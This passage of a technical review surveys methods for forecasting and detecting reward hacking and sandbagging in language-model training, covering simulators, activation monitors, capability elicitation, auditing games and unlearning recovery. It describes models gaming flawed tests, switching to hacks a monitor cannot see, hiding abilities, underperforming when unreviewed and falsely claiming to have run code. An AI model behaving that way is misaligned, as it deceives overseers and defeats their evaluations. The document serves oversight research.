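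Models also differ in how readily they learn to hack. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks, and that in supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized hacking across problems much more readily than Qwen 3. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training algorithms for models that also process images. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, was among the more exploitable algorithms with a 2-billion-weight model but had the lowest hacking rate with an 8-billion-weight model. SimHack transferred well from 0.6B to 4B models, but Deng and colleagues used only GRPO, and a ranking of algorithms based on small reference runs might have been wrong.

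SimHack uses only labels for the target model's attempts, not its weights, so anyone who can sample from the model can use it, and two models that behave alike before training get the same forecast. It can reproduce a hack's takeover during training even when linear extrapolation of the weights would miss it. However, it needs many samples. Sampling 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems produces about a million attempts, roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step training run generates at the default settings. Even then, a hack that occurs less than once in 1,000 attempts on a given problem will often not appear, and SimHack has to use a small assumed probability instead.

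The research group EleutherAI has tried to measure such tiny probabilities without waiting for the hack to occur. The researchers started the model's written reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and corrected for how unlikely the model was to write those words itself. If the model would begin that way once in a million attempts, and 5% of such beginnings end in an exploit, this adds 0.00000005 to the estimated rate. To find natural-sounding beginnings, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning and let it write the reasoning.

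They tested this on GPT-OSS-20b while it learned exploits through supervised fine-tuning, which was more predictable than reinforcement learning. Early estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low, but the trend in these estimates over the first few checkpoints perfectly separated the kinds of exploit that later passed a rate of 10% from those that didn't. The researchers think this test was too easy, because it mostly required distinguishing a model trained on exploits from models trained on other data.

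The estimates were low because early exploits often appear without any reasoning about them. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the 56 exploits the researchers found had no exploit-related words anywhere in the reasoning, compared with 16.7% much later in training. The first hacks look like accidents, so a monitor that looks for a model planning a hack will miss them.

### PRIME: testing checkpoints during a run

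Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied the ability a model learns between its first accidental hacks and the point where hacking becomes routine, which they call PRIME. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO on competition programming problems. The tests that determined the reward had three known loopholes, one of which let a solution return an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed at least 80% of these tests but less than 10% of a complete test suite.

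PRIME has three components:

- correctness self-assessment, or judging whether a solution really solves the problem
- proxy recognition, or predicting whether the flawed tests would accept it
- exploit reasoning, or explaining how a solution could pass the tests without solving the problem

To measure the components, the team showed every checkpoint the same problems and solutions, without test results, and asked one question per component. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The overall PRIME score is the share of known hacks for which the checkpoint scored at least 4 on all three questions.

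The self-assessment component crossed the team's threshold at about step 27, followed by proxy recognition at step 47 and exploit reasoning at step 103. The overall score passed 0.35 at about step 124, 40 steps before sustained hacking (a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row) began at step 164. Beigi and colleagues chose 0.35 to describe this run and say that nearby values give the same order. An overseer would have to set the threshold before the run, and nobody has tested how often an alarm set that way would be false.

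The model's explanations of known hacks changed over the same period. At step 40, it described 82% of the hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it described 14% that way and acknowledged that the solution was wrong in 74% of cases. This is consistent with EleutherAI's observation that hacking starts by accident and later becomes deliberate.

The team also sorted 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking by their current hacking rate and PRIME score, then looked at the hacking rate 20 steps later:

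| Hacking rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

Checkpoints with a high score but little apparent hacking went on to hack more than checkpoints with a low score that were already hacking noticeably, so an overseer who monitored only the hacking rate would have worried about the wrong checkpoints.

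However, the PRIME score rises steadily during training, so among checkpoints with the same hacking rate, those with high scores were probably later and therefore closer to the takeover anyway. The table controls for current hacking but not for the training step, so the score may predict the takeover partly because it tracks how long the model has trained. A better test would be to predict onset in new runs where hacking starts much earlier or later.

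At about step 180, when the hacking rate was 40%, the team copied the model and continued training under different rewards. With the complete test suite as the reward, hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. In another copy, trained with a random reward, the PRIME score fell back to about 0.15.

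A lower hacking rate after a loophole is fixed partway through a run therefore doesn't prove that the problem has gone. The surviving ability may not have caused the relapse, though. The model was still hacking 3% of the time when the flawed tests returned, and by Prime Intellect's figures a behavior that common can take over within about 20 steps. Bringing the flawed tests back for the copy trained on random rewards would help separate the two explanations, because that copy had a similar hacking rate (4% to 7%) but a low PRIME score.

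When the team closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the one still open. It could explain that exploit 12 to 17 steps before using it heavily.

Hacking depended heavily on model size. The model with 1.5 billion weights had a final PRIME score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%, while the one with 7 billion had a score of 0.62 and a rate of 48%. A developer using the smaller model for reference runs would have concluded that this environment was nearly safe. But in SimHack's environment, even a model with 0.6 billion weights hacked enough for the simulator to learn from, perhaps because the hack there, rewriting a test function that the prompt names, is easier to discover.

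### Monitors that read activations

Asking a model questions works only if it answers openly, so several groups look at activations instead. Beigi and colleagues recorded activations just before the model answered each question. They then computed a direction for each component by comparing high-scoring with low-scoring answers, the same method used for persona vectors. These directions separated high from low scores on new examples with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, and they revealed each component four to seven steps earlier than the model's answers did. Removing all three directions from the activations cut the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding accuracy, but the model also failed more problems outright.

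An overseer couldn't get the earlier warning on a first run, because the team computed the directions at step 200, after hacking had taken over, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. At step 22 of a new run, the overseer would have to use directions from a previous run, which might not fit the new one.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They passed both models' activations through sparse autoencoders and trained a simple classifier in each layer to tell the two apart. They averaged the classifiers' outputs over tokens and layers to get the probability that a response is a hack. They then tested this monitor on adapters it had not seen, whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples.

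On these mixed adapters, the monitor's F1 score was between 0.76 and 0.95 for three model families, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the responses. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of hacks caught, and 1 is perfect.) The average alarm level also rose with the share of hacking examples in the data. But Wilhelm and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and their monitor detects hacking as the model writes a response rather than predicting how the model will behave after further training.

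Two studies tracked similar signals during reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) compares three directions in activation space and finds that the one for taking shortcuts tracks hacking most closely. It also describes hacking that declines and then rebounds, especially when honest reward is scarce during the decline, so extrapolating from the decline would give a badly wrong forecast. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses a behavioral signal based on how little of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward. This signal rises sharply when hacking begins, at the same time as the reward, so it's better suited to confirming that hacking has taken over than to predicting that it will.

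### Exploits nobody has listed

All these methods depend on someone having identified the exploit beforehand:

| Method | Earliest use | What it needs to know about exploits | What it needs from other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimHack | before the run | a detector that labels every attempt | reference runs with the same problems and loophole (ten in the main test) |
| PRIME questions | first checkpoints | a set of known hacks | at least one run to set an alarm threshold |
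| PRIME directions | first checkpoints | the same set, with scored answers | a late checkpoint from a run that hacked |
| Wilhelm's monitor | while the model responds | examples of hacking to train on | a model fine-tuned on those examples |
| EleutherAI's estimates | first checkpoints | examples and a checker for each kind of exploit | a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits |

If a model in SimHack's environment found a way to crash the grader and collect the reward, the detector would label those attempts "other". Attempts with that label have no influence of their own in the simulator, so the new exploit could never spread there, even if it spread quickly in real training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call their target "detectable" reward hacking.

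*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that ordinary training in its environments sometimes led to a mixture of hacks that the monitor could detect and hacks that it couldn't. Penalizing the detectable ones made models switch to the others. Using a forecast to choose a training recipe puts less pressure on the model to make that switch, because no gradient rewards it for evading the detector. But someone who screens hundreds of recipes for low predicted hacking could still favor one that produces hacks nobody measures. Checking honest accuracy as well, as Deng and colleagues did, offers some protection, since an unmeasured hack would raise the reward without producing correct solutions.

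Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method can guarantee that an overseer will find unlisted exploits by studying the training run itself. Suppose two developers train identical models with the same tests, which check only short lists. One wants a program that sorts short lists, and the other wants one that sorts any list. Both models learn the same trick, which fails on long lists. This is a correct solution for the first developer and a hack for the second, but the two runs have the same rewards, gradients and weights at every step. An overseer can't tell from those records which developer has a problem, because the developers' goals were not part of the training.

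The proof covers every possible definition of correctness, so it rules out guarantees but not good guesses. A language model can often judge from the problem statement that a trick isn't what the author meant. PRIME may have an advantage over SimHack here, because PRIME's questions don't mention any particular exploit. An overseer could ask those questions about the solutions that currently earn the most reward, rather than about a fixed set of known hacks. If the model answered that a solution would pass the tests without solving the problem, and explained why, the overseer would have found a new exploit. Beigi and colleagues didn't try this. The nearest evidence is that their activation directions still worked on a kind of exploit that wasn't used to compute the directions, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86, though all the exploits targeted the same test software.

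To find exploits the detector misses, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some accepted answers against the real goal. If 1% of the rewarded attempts in a reference run used an unknown exploit, checking 300 random rewarded attempts would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that used it. The developer could then add the exploit to the detector and run SimHack again. The audit covers only exploits the reference model can find, and a larger model may find others.

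## Sandbagging and the abilities that training would bring out

Reward hacking inflates a model's score, while sandbagging lowers it. Sandbagging raises two separate questions for anyone planning further training. The first is whether the run will teach the model to underperform, and the second is whether a model that already scores low has abilities that a little training would bring out. Researchers have worked far more on the second question because they can check any answer by training the model.

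### What a low score leaves open

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get such answers. A reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, but it can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a dictionary. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody can try every prompt. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) add that a model with a latent ability can start training with the same score as a model that lacks it.

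On a multiple-choice test, a model that knows nothing should score at chance, so a score well below chance implies that the model knows the answers and avoids them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this idea from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to detect patients who feign memory loss. On 100 four-option questions, random guessing would give ten or fewer correct answers only about once in 7,000 attempts. But when the paper's small models were told to underperform, they tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that imitates a weaker one would also escape this check, because its score would stay above chance.

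### Fine-tuning as a measurement

Another approach is to train the model briefly on good demonstrations and see how fast its score rises. If it already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to raise the score.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on password-locked models, whose hidden ability is known. For coding, they trained a model with 7 billion weights to solve problems properly when the prompt contained a password and to imitate the much weaker Pythia-1B when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked model on correct solutions without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each multiple-choice answer contains little information. Demonstrations from one field of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each field had its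 own password.

How much ability fine-tuning brings out depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many answers the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If a new model can do better than the developer's best demonstrations, the developer may underestimate its hidden ability.

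If nobody can write good demonstrations but a program can grade answers, reinforcement learning is an alternative. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding, but it did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and, as with rare exploits, rarely produced a correct answer that training could reinforce.

Donoway and colleagues turn the speed of learning into a number, the excess description length:

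$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

The sum adds up the loss on each new answer just before the model trains on it. The second term is the total loss the finished model would have on $n$ new answers. The difference estimates how much useful information the model learned from the data.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four answers, which gives a loss of 2 bits per question, and both have a loss of 0.2 bits after training on 100 examples. If one model's loss stays at 2 bits for three examples and then drops to 0.2, its EDL is 3 × 1.8 = 5.4 bits. If the other's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples, its EDL is about 90 bits. The two models score the same as each other both before and after training, but the second had much more to learn.

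Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap. However, a fast early rise in performance can also mean the model has only learned the expected answer format.

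*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measurement to look for hidden behaviors. The team fine-tunes a model on overt examples of a behavior while updating only a random fraction of the adapter's weights, then divides the resulting behavior score by the score from training the whole adapter. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it did not run, though the team's ordinary test prompts did not reveal this. With 5% of the adapter trained, the ratio for this behavior was 0.64. It was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an earlier large search of prompts had brought out.

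An auditor doesn't know in advance what fraction of the weights to train. Training too few teaches nothing and training all of them teaches every behavior, so the auditor needs to try several fractions and compare the model with controls. The method was also weak on leaving tasks unfinished, the behavior most like sandbagging. Kane and colleagues built five models that each misbehave only when told that nobody will review their answers, and one of them leaves tasks unfinished. Training 5% of the weights hardly taught even this model to do so openly, but training larger fractions did separate it from its control.

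### Auditing games

The experiments with password-locked models measured how much ability training recovers when researchers know that something is hidden. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether auditors could tell which models were hiding abilities. A red team prepared five models. Cedar and Oak were both made from Llama-3.3-70B. Cedar imitated the weaker Llama-3.1-8B on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, though two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion.

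A blue team of three to four people had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then 80 more with training allowed. To win, it had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each benign model at most 50%. Its probabilities of sandbagging were:

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
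| Oak | sandbags on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditing team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would average 2.5 per phase. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar." Yew was a copy of the model that the team had been given as a trustworthy reference, padded to look larger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to perform better, and it mistook Yew's ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

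Reading transcripts and trying different prompts misled the team most often, because benign models also made strange mistakes and performed better with odd prompts. Probes trained to detect deception in activations did better and correctly gave Cedar high scores. But they also reacted to harmless habits of phrasing, and the team did not rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that such probes vary from model to model and generalize poorly between kinds of deception.

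Training gave the best results. For each task, the team fine-tuned a model on one correct transcript from a Claude model and looked for a jump in accuracy. This fully restored Cedar's abilities. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but doing so later raised Oak's accuracy on them by about 35 points. Training Oak on other tasks had revealed nothing, so training doesn't always unlock abilities as broadly as Greenblatt and colleagues saw.

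The jumps also appeared in honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, and the reference model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Oak's jump was much larger than the 13 points its password unlocked, so most of it was not withheld ability in the intended sense. An auditor trying to catch sandbagging needs to separate withheld ability from other causes of a jump, but the higher score is enough for someone who only wants to know what the model could do after a little training.

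The game can't provide reliable detection rates, since it involved one blue team and five models. In an easier trial game, the team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no benign model. Results with password-locked models may also overstate how well training brings out hidden abilities. In a toy experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models that had learned the lock from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned it through fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes newer test models that are more resistant to both prompting and training.

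### Noise and edited activations

In 2024, Tice and others proposed adding random noise to a model's weights to test whether it is holding back. Noise usually makes a model worse, but if the model is holding back, noise might disrupt whatever causes the underperformance and raise its score. They measure this with the improvement ratio, which is the best accuracy at any noise level divided by the accuracy without noise. If accuracy is 40% without noise and reaches 50% at some noise level, the ratio is 1.25.

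The auditing researchers tested the effect of adding noise after their game. The ratio of accuracy with noise to accuracy without it averaged 1.094 on tasks where models were sandbagging and 1.038 where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the two groups overlapped too much to classify individual cases. Cedar's accuracy often rose with noise even when the password had already unlocked the model. Models that had merely been told to underperform gave ratios of about 2, so the test may work better on superficial sandbagging. Choosing the best of several imprecise measurements also tends to push the ratio above 1 when the added noise has no real effect.

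A more targeted method edits activations. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, compute a direction $v$ that separates a model's honest activations from its sandbagging ones, using the same method as persona vectors. During a sandbagging run, they change the activation $h$ in one layer to

$$h + (t^* - h \cdot v)\,v$$

where $t^*$ is the average honest value along that direction. If that value is 2 and the current one is −3, the edit adds 5 units of $v$ and leaves everything else alone. The layer matters. An edit that comes too early can be overwritten by later layers, and one that comes too late finds the answer already chosen.

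The edit worked in 28 of 33 runs with models of 7 to 8 billion weights, and the median run recovered 96% of the accuracy gap on school science questions. It failed at every layer in models whose training had moved the activations of many layers away from their honest values. Replaying activations stored from runs with the password restored accuracy in those models too. Both methods show that the ability is present without teaching the model anything, which fine-tuning can't do. But computing $v$ requires examples of the same model answering honestly, and an auditor who suspects sandbagging may not have any.

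That limitation may help explain less favorable results elsewhere. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of unlocking models without the password. According to its summary, fine-tuning was the most effective, worked examples in the prompt and prefilled answers did moderately well, and activation steering was ineffective.

### Knowledge that returns after removal

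Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous material, a process called unlearning. If the model then scores lower on tests of that material, the knowledge may be gone or only harder to reach.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearned facts remain in a model's weights. They fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The fine-tuning data couldn't have taught the models these facts, so they must still have been in the weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) had similarly found, in small models, that fine-tuning barely alters pretrained abilities and that further training can revive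 those that seem lost.

Fine-tuning can still restore abilities that newer unlearning methods were meant to remove. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that nearly all of a model's performance on a test of hazardous biology knowledge returned after 200 training steps of eight examples each. None of the methods it compares resisted fine-tuning, though its own held up best when the training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles.

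Fine-tuning can bring back forgotten material even when the new data don't contain it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes this recovery after fine-tuning on a separate, benign dataset. The proper control is a model retrained from the start without the material, which shouldn't recover any of it from such data. A developer who tests a model after unlearning and then fine-tunes it for a customer could release it with knowledge it didn't show in the test.

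*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) provides especially direct evidence that a model's current scores aren't enough to predict what retraining will recover. Checkpoints from two unlearning procedures scored almost the same on the removed material, but after identical attempts to retrain them, one procedure's checkpoints consistently recovered less of it.

### Forecasting what a later model will be able to do

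Fine-tuning can also give early notice of abilities that present models don't show at all. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, studied tasks on which language models perform at chance until their pretraining loss falls below some threshold $E$, and then improve. Fine-tuning on the task lets weaker models, with a higher loss, get past chance. The more data it uses, the weaker the models can be. Snell and colleagues model performance as

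$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $D$ the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. They fit the curve to many small fine-tuning runs, then extend it down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

For instance, if $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.7$, the threshold is a loss of 2.05 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples and 1.93 with 100. With five examples it is 1.78, so a model should be able to do the task from a five-example prompt once its pretraining loss falls below 1.78.

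The team fitted the curve using checkpoints of a model with 3 billion weights and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the real one on all four tests. The researchers then withheld the better checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. For the earliest successful forecast on MMLU, the first models to show the ability had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model used to make the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for school mathematics and about 2 for the other two tests. However, a mathematics forecast based on somewhat better checkpoints narrowly failed.

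Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion weights, but the series had no model of that size to test this. They note that OpenAI had forecast performance across a thousandfold increase in compute for abilities that models already show, so a factor of four gives little warning. They also left open whether fine-tuning reveals an existing ability or speeds up its formation. The later work on excess description length offers a way to investigate that.

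### Will a run teach a model to underperform?

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests two ways sandbagging could arise by accident. Shallow unlearning might hide a dangerous ability instead of removing it, and training against refusals might lead a model to do a task badly instead of openly declining it.

AlignmentForecastBench comes closest to forecasting sandbagging, but its labels record whether a model picks the sandbagging answer to a multiple-choice question, not whether the model scores below its ability on tests. We found no forecast of an actual drop in scores.

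Such a forecast would need reference runs with reliable labels, and these are hard to get. The rules of the auditing game barred benign models from losing more than five points on any test, because the referees had no dependable way to confirm that a model had really lost an ability. Brief fine-tuning before and after a run could provide a rough label, as in these invented scores:

| | Ordinary score | Score after one demonstration |
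|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 60% | 65% |
| After the run, ability still present | 40% | 65% |
| After the run, ability mostly lost | 40% | 45% |

The ordinary score falls by 20 points in both cases, but in one a single demonstration brings the ability back. This would show that training had suppressed the ability without removing it, much as a corrected reward suppressed hacking in the PRIME experiments while the underlying ability remained. It would not show that the model was underperforming deliberately.

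### Forecasts without a trial run

We found no method that predicts from weights alone what abilities training would bring out. Fine-tuning, including the version that trains only a fraction of an adapter, is a trial run of further training. Noise tests and activation edits don't require training, but they still require running the model on the task.

*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) comes closest to replacing the trial run with a calculation. It studies knowledge-graph embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent people, places and the relations between them. It uses a kernel like the one described earlier to derive a formula for how fine-tuning on retained facts affects forgotten ones. The control is a retrained model given the same fine-tuning. The formula requires the fine-tuning data as well as the weights, and it assumes that the model responds linearly to training. Language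 models may not, but unlearned checkpoints that have equal scores and recover at different rates would be a good test.

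## Cost, error rates and access at the scale of frontier models

Researchers have tested most of these forecasters on models far smaller than the ones overseers worry about most. A model with 500 billion weights, close to the size of the Marin Hero Run, would have about 1,860 weight matrices if all its weights were in square matrices 16,384 numbers wide.

### Fitting a large model into a reader

The Weight Oracle, which turns each row of a weight matrix into one input token, worked on networks with about 2,000 weights. The large model has 250 million times as many. Its matrices have about 30 million rows, so a language model with a million-token context could take in about 3% of them. Each row would also lose detail, because it holds 16,384 numbers, while Qwen 2.5 3B, the language model behind the Weight Oracle, represents a token with 2,048. Qwen 2.5 3B was also 1.5 million times as large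 as the networks it was used on, whereas a language model used on a frontier model could hardly be much larger than its target.

LoRA adapters are more manageable. A rank-32 adapter for the large model has about 60,000 singular terms, which a reader like W2T could plausibly process. But this helps only with runs that train an adapter, and a developer's main runs usually change all the weights.

A reader for those runs would have to work on compressed weights. How much a method can compress depends on what information it uses. The first-order rule uses only dot products between gradients, which random projection preserves well. Random projection replaces a gradient with $k$ random combinations of its entries, which changes cosine similarities by about $1/\sqrt{k}$. In Nadaf's experiment, the similarities for ordinary chat and insecure code differed by 0.0041. With $k$ = 4,096, the typical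 error is 0.016, which would hide that difference. With $k$ = 1,000,000, the error falls to 0.001, and the projection is still 500,000 times smaller than the full gradient.

Nobody knows beforehand which details matter to a weight reader. Suppose a backdoor adds one singular term to one of the 1,860 matrices and makes up 1% of that matrix's squared size. If the matrices are equally large, the backdoor accounts for about 0.0005% of the total, so a code that reproduced 99.9% of the squared size of the weights could leave it out.

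A decompressed model could behave like the original and still respond differently to further training, so checking its behavior would not be enough for forecasting. For example, two tiny models can both compute $f(x) = abx$, one with $a = b = 1$ and the other with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$. Their outputs are the same for every input, but the kernel of the input $x = 1$ with itself, $a^2 + b^2$, is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second. One small step of gradient descent on the same example at $x = 1$ therefore moves the second model's output about 50 times as far. Some of the graph networks described earlier ignore this kind of rescaling by design, which suits reading present behavior but discards information that a forecaster needs.

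### The price of reference runs

Methods that learn from reference runs need finished training runs as examples. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 hours on A100 GPUs to record SimHack's 325 runs. A run averaged about 13 hours for the model with 0.6 billion weights and 49 hours for the one with 4 billion.

A rough estimate for larger models can assume that the cost of a run grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that everything else stays the same, including the number of steps, the use of adapters and the limit of 1,536 tokens per attempt. In GPU hours, this gives:

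| Model size | One run | Ten runs | 325 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 49 | 490 | 16,000 |
| 70 billion | 860 | 8,600 | 280,000 |
| 500 billion | 6,100 | 61,000 | 2.0 million |

Assuming that compute grows in proportion to the number of weights may be slightly too pessimistic. Between the two model sizes that Deng and colleagues used, the number of weights grew 6.7-fold, but the compute for a training step grew only 4.6-fold. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token. If the large model used 40 billion weights per token, a run would take about 490 hours instead of 6,100.

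The length of the attempts could matter far more, because a model learning to work as an agent may write much more than 1,536 tokens per attempt. If attempts were 100 times as long and the model used all its weights, 325 runs would take at least 200 million GPU hours, or 12 weeks on 100,000 GPUs. Each predictor in the Small CNN Zoo learned from 15,000 runs. That many runs at this scale would take 92 million GPU hours even with short attempts.

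SimHack avoids most of this by learning from small models. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours. But it must also sample the target model about a million times before training, and Deng and colleagues don't report the GPU hours for that step. The average training run with the 4-billion-weight model produced about 49,000 attempts. If generating those attempts took a third of the run's compute, the initial sampling would take about 340 GPU hours, about as much as seven training runs.

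That ratio would stay about the same for a larger target, because sampling and training would both take more compute. At 500 billion weights, the samples would take about 42,000 hours. SimHack would then save compute only for a developer who would otherwise do more than about seven real runs. It would still be worthwhile for anyone comparing several recipes, because even five real runs per recipe predicted the median onset less accurately than SimHack did. Using 256 samples per problem, as Deng and colleagues did in their environment with visible example tests, would take less compute than two training runs but would miss more of the rare hacks.

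### How far transfer has been tested

SimHack's main test covered a 6.7-fold increase in size, within one model family and on the same programming problems, whereas going from 4 billion to 500 billion weights is a 125-fold increase. Snell and colleagues' forecasts of new abilities went from 3 billion to 13 billion weights. AlignmentForecastBench went further, from weaker models to GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but its forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is for any model. Li and Liu's forecast for the Marin Hero Run was for a model of the right size, but it predicted only loss and needed measurements from the start of the target run.

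Small models may also rarely show the behavior, as with the 1.5-billion-weight model in the PRIME experiments, so a simulator would have few hacks to learn from.

A developer could test transfer in steps. Starting from SimHack's 4 billion weights, two more increases by the same factor would give models with about 27 billion and 178 billion weights. Ten runs at each size would take about 25,000 GPU hours, roughly as much as four runs of the large model, and would show whether the forecasts get worse as the target grows. The remaining increase to 500 billion would be less than threefold.

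### False alarms when failures are rare

On backdoors triggered by the first token, the Weight Oracle could catch 94% of backdoored networks while flagging 20% of clean ones. Suppose that a forecaster of training runs did equally well, and that 1 run in 100 would go wrong. Out of 10,000 planned runs, 100 would go wrong, and the forecaster would flag 94 of them. It would also flag 1,980 of the 9,900 sound runs. Only 94 of the 2,074 alarms, or 4.5%, would be right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

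$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of runs that would go wrong, $s$ the share of those that the forecaster flags, and $f$ the share of sound runs that it flags. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the result depends heavily on $\pi$:

| Runs that would go wrong | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
| 1 in 5 | 54% |

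The last row is close to AlignmentForecastBench, where about 22% of the test cases were failures. A forecaster can therefore look useful on a benchmark with this many failures and still produce mostly false alarms in ordinary development, where failures are rarer.

If 1 training run in 100 goes wrong, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 1% for half the alarms to be correct. Showing this takes about 300 sound runs without a false alarm, which would require 1.8 million GPU hours for models with 500 billion weights. The Weight Oracle's test included only 50 clean networks, so even zero false alarms would have been consistent with a false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

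A company that canceled every flagged run would cancel about 20 sound runs for each bad one. The same forecaster would be much more useful for deciding which finished models get a closer audit. It flags about 21 of 100 runs, and the bad run is among them 94% of the time, compared with 21% if the same number were chosen at random.

Auditing only the flagged runs could save a lot of labor. The team in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* had 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 per model. At that rate, the flagged runs would take about 1,000 person-hours, compared with 4,800 for all 100. Audits also make mistakes. If an audit caught 90% of bad models and wrongly failed 10% of sound ones, and its errors were unrelated to the forecaster's, about 30% of the models that failed both checks would be bad. Those error rates are much better than the team in the auditing game achieved.

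False alarms matter even less when a developer only has to choose between recipes. Suppose a developer draws two recipes at random and uses the one with the lower predicted risk. If 1 recipe in 100 is bad and the forecaster's AUROC is 0.80, the chance of using a bad recipe falls from 1% to 0.4%. Most of the forecaster's mistakes only lead the developer to use one sound recipe instead of another. But a ranking can't show that the best recipe is safe, because two recipes for the same task may well share a flawed dataset.

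### Choosing recipes by their scores

A developer who scores many recipes and uses the best one will tend to pick a recipe whose risk the forecaster has underestimated. Suppose that each score $s$, measured from the average, is the recipe's true risk $T$ plus an unrelated error. If both follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_E$, the expected true risk is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s$$

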